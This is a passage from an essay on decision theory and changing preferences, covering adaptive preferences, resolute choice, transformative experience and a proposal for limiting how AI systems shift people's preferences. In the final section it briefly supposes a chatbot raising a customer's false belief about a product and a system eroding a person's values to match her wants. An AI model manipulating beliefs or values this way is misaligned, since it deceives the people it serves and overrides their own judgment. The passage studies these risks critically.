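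Gwern replies that the argument requires an adviser who never errs, a standard no ethical system could meet. A reader of the summary suggests treating two lives as incomparable when equally informed versions of a person disagree about them. Norlin points out that Rosati's objections apply only to *full* information, and that a theory could require only as much as the person is capable of knowing. That is enough for the two projects, because the decision maker can keep the earnings and the noise in mind together, but not for choices that would profoundly change her.

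### The fox and the grapes

In a fable by Aesop, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter from a 1983 book by the social theorist Jon Elster, uses the fox to challenge the idea that satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society. By that test, keeping the grapes from the fox seems to do him no harm, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive.

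Fixing an objective early can lock in adaptive preferences, which form when people stop wanting what they think they can't have. In Aesop's fable, the fox decides he doesn't want the grapes because he can't reach them. If an analyst records that as his preference, an optimiser won't get him the grapes even if it can reach them.

Some adaptation is surely reasonable. A person who can't become a concert pianist may decide to teach instead, and come to love it. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it, but he has trouble saying how it differs from what the fox does when he decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three proposals in Elster's book and rejects them all. Both processes have causes, so causation can't be the difference. Unconsciousness can't be the difference either, because hunger and sleepiness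 also arise without a conscious decision, and nobody thinks they threaten our autonomy.

The third proposal is that a change is acceptable if it follows from the person's own view of what she ought to want. Colburn objects with a case from Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but wishes she did. If she suppresses her reluctance, she follows her higher-order preference but seems less free as a result.

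Colburn himself attributes the fault to covert influence, which means that the preference has an explanation the person necessarily can't see. The fox's contempt depends on his not noticing where it came from, while the teacher can say openly that she chose teaching because the concert hall was closed to her. A practical check would be to tell the decision maker what probably caused her new preference and ask whether she still holds it. Koopmans's advice to adjust preferences to opportunities passes this check because people would be following it knowingly. The check isn't conclusive, because Friedman's obedient wife might hear the whole explanation and still approve of her upbringing.

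### When the plan and the later preference conflict

A decision maker can sometimes predict that her preferences will change. Suppose that in January she can choose project A or project B. If she chooses B, she must decide in June whether to add evening shifts, which bother nobody, or night shifts, which earn more but keep the neighbours awake. She expects that by June, after months of looking at the possible earnings, she will have stopped caring about the neighbours.

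| Outcome | Worth to her in January | Worth to her in June |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 6 | 6 |
| Project B with evening shifts | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Project B with night shifts | 5.5 | 7 |

A naive chooser ignores the coming change. She starts B in January, meaning to add evening shifts, and in June adds night shifts, which is the worst outcome by her January standard. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do in June and treats evening shifts as unavailable. That leaves A at 6 or B with night shifts at 5.5, so she picks A. A resolute chooser starts B and adds evening shifts in June as planned, although by then she prefers night shifts. The economist Robert Strotz described the first two in the 1950s, and the philosopher Edward McClennen later defended the third.

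Sophisticated choosers can also restrict their own later choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Odysseus, who had his crew bind him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. If the decision maker could sign a contract with the neighbours that banned night shifts and cost her 0.2, B would be worth 6.3 to her in January, and she would sign.

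Without such a contract, the sophisticated chooser gets A, which both her January self and her June self rank below evening shifts. This is a strong argument for resoluteness. McClennen and David Gauthier hold that a rational person follows the way of deliberating that best serves her concerns, even when it requires an act that does not. Their critics point to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day, and she gets the money before the time comes to drink it. On McClennen and Gauthier's view, she should form the intention and then drink the toxin, which many people find absurd because drinking it gains her nothing by then.

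Michael Bratman offers a narrower reason for sticking to a plan, which is that the planner would later regret abandoning it. This helps separate a temptation from a lasting change. If the decision maker will care about the neighbours again by December, she will regret the night shifts, so she has Bratman's reason to keep to the plan. If she never cares again, she may regret passing up the 7, and the argument for the plan largely disappears.

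The economist Peter Hammond's "consequentialist" hypothesis is stricter. As *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) explains, it requires that a single rule for choosing among possible consequences account for what a person does in every decision tree, including whatever part of a tree remains after some choices. All three choosers violate it. Offered all three outcomes at once in January, each would take evening shifts, yet the naive chooser ends up with night shifts and the sophisticated one with A. The resolute chooser keeps to evening shifts in June, but would pick night shifts if she faced the same two options that month without an earlier plan. The hypothesis therefore rules out the change in her ranking and is no guide to handling it.

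Benkert, Matysková and Starkov (2025), in *Strategic Attribute Learning*, model a person who gathers information now and acts on it later, when her preferences may have changed. They find that being naive about the change can be an advantage. Their main model suggests why. Suppose there is a single unknown fact, and she expects her later self to react to it more than twice as strongly as she now thinks right. By her present standard, she does better not to investigate at all. A naive person would investigate, so her later self would at least know the fact.

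An optimiser with a fixed objective applies a resolute strategy on the decision maker's behalf. If it is given her January ranking, it will run evening shifts in June whatever she says by then. An optimiser that always follows her current ranking will behave like the naive chooser.

### Outcomes that nobody can value in advance

So far the decision maker has known how much each outcome would be worth to her, in January and in June. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that she can't know this for some of life's largest choices. Someone who has never tasted durian can't tell what it is like from a description, and Paul thinks the same is true of having a first child. Becoming a parent may also change what a person cares about. Calculating expected utility requires a utility for each outcome, and before the birth a prospective parent can't assign one to parenthood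 based on what it will be like for her.

One reply, from Richard Pettigrew, is that she can treat the unknown utility like any other uncertainty and estimate it by asking other people. If the experience of similar parents indicates a 60 per cent chance that parenthood will be worth 8 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it will be worth 2, its expected utility is 5.6. Paul objects that a person who settles such a question by statistics no longer makes the choice from her own point of view. Paul suggests she ask instead whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become.

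Pettigrew's reply seems right about the arithmetic, since people act on other people's reports all the time. Wanting to find out what parenthood is like is also only one of many reasons to have a child, and it doesn't help someone choose between two unfamiliar lives that would both be revealing. But the statistics don't remove the problem of changing tastes. Parents who say they are glad they had children are judging by preferences that parenthood may have given them. Judging finished outcomes has the same limitation. The evaluator knows in hindsight what the experience was like, but if it changed her, she is judging it by her later preferences.

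### Weighing earlier and later selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that a person facing such a choice should treat her past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group. Each self assigns a utility to every outcome, and she maximises a weighted average of these utilities. Past selves get some weight partly because later selves have benefited from their sacrifices.

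In the January and June example, let w be the weight of the January self and 1 − w the weight of the June self. Evening shifts are worth 6.5 whatever the weights, while night shifts are worth

5.5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 1.5w

Night shifts win only if w is below one third. Project A, which the sophisticated chooser picked, never wins.

The calculation assumes that a unit of utility means the same in January and June. A person's choices at one date don't establish this, because multiplying all her utilities at that date by ten would not change those choices. If the gap of 0.5 between night and evening shifts in June equalled 5 on the January scale, night shifts would win for any w below five sixths. Economists have the same difficulty when they compare different people, though someone who remembers her earlier feelings may have more evidence for the comparison.

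The weights are disputable too. The January self may think that the June self has been corrupted and deserves no weight, while the June self may dismiss the January self as sentimental. Many people would also deny that past wishes count once nobody holds them. A woman who wanted to drive trains when she was eight hardly owes it to her younger self to apply for the job. Giving weight to future selves raises a different worry, because a choice can determine which future self there will be, and it might be made to create one who is easy to please, as in Bob's case.

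Someone who can't defend any particular weights could keep both sets of utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Isaac Levi's rule that an option is acceptable only if it is best according to at least one of the utility functions under consideration. This excludes A and lets the decision maker choose either kind of shift. Taking the argument further may require a moral view about the neighbours, whose claim to a night's sleep doesn't depend on her tastes.

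### Limits on how preferences may change

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran (2026), focuses on how a person's preferences change rather than on whether her earlier or later ones should count. It proposes that an AI system try to improve her well-being over time, using only policies that respect five limits on how they change her, including a cap on influence.

| Constraint | What it asks | How someone might measure it |
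|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values shouldn't conflict too much over time | Differences between the actions or rankings that each layer favours |
| Reflective endorsement | The person shouldn't reject the course of events when she looks back | Her dissatisfaction at the end, compared with available alternatives |
| Bounded influence | The system shouldn't shift her preferences too far or too fast | Distance from her expected preferences under a baseline policy |
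| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind her preferences shouldn't grow | Error scores for her beliefs or forecasts |
| Empowerment | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open | How strongly her actions affect what happens next |

Epistemic integrity matters most for corrected beliefs. For every belief b that influences her preferences, the expected error at the next step must be no larger than the error now:

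E[error(b at t + 1)] ≤ error(b at t)

For forecasts, Kanwal and Tran suggest measures such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave an event and the outcome, scored as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the decision maker gives B a 20 per cent chance of finishing ahead, and B will finish ahead. Her error is 0.8² = 0.64. Accurate news that raises her forecast to 90 per cent reduces the error to 0.01, so the system may tell her. If a chatbot raises a customer's confidence that a product has a feature, which it actually lacks, from 30 to 95 per cent, the error rises from 0.09 to about 0.90, and the chatbot breaks the rule.

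Kanwal and Tran say that a system may reduce errors where reliable evidence exists, but the formula forbids only making them worse. A system could therefore comply by never mentioning the optimal policy, which would leave the decision maker's forecast at 20 per cent. The formula also does not restrict changes of taste that involve no factual error, such as her loss of interest in the neighbours.

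The other constraints are supposed to deal with those changes, but some of them can favour the wrong ones. In January, her short-term wants might rank night shifts first, evening shifts second and A third, while her values rank evening shifts first, A second and night shifts third, so the two layers disagree about two of the three pairs. A system could remove the conflict by helping her resist the night shifts, or by wearing down her concern for the neighbours until her values matched her wants. Both would improve the coherence score, and in the second case she might well endorse the result when she looked back. The cap on influence would then be the only constraint that could prevent the change, provided it was set low enough.

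Empowerment, which preserves a person's options, can also work against her when she expects to be tempted. In an example from *Dynamic choice*, a set of University of Helsinki lecture slides, a diner who doesn't know what she will feel like eating should prefer a restaurant that serves pizza, pasta and salad to one that serves only salad. But if she wants to eat healthily and expects to give in to the pizza, she should choose the salad restaurant.

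Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch and report no test of it. The system can't observe preferences or beliefs directly, so it has to infer both from what people do and say. People must also decide how to divide preferences into layers, how much conflict, regret and influence to tolerate, which evidence determines whether a belief is mistaken, and what baseline to compare the system with. For a tutoring program, a human tutor might be a better baseline than no tutor. Kanwal and Tran accept that using no intervention as the baseline can limit manipulation but doesn't suit people whose existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Helping them may require a large change in their preferences, and someone has to judge which ones need it.
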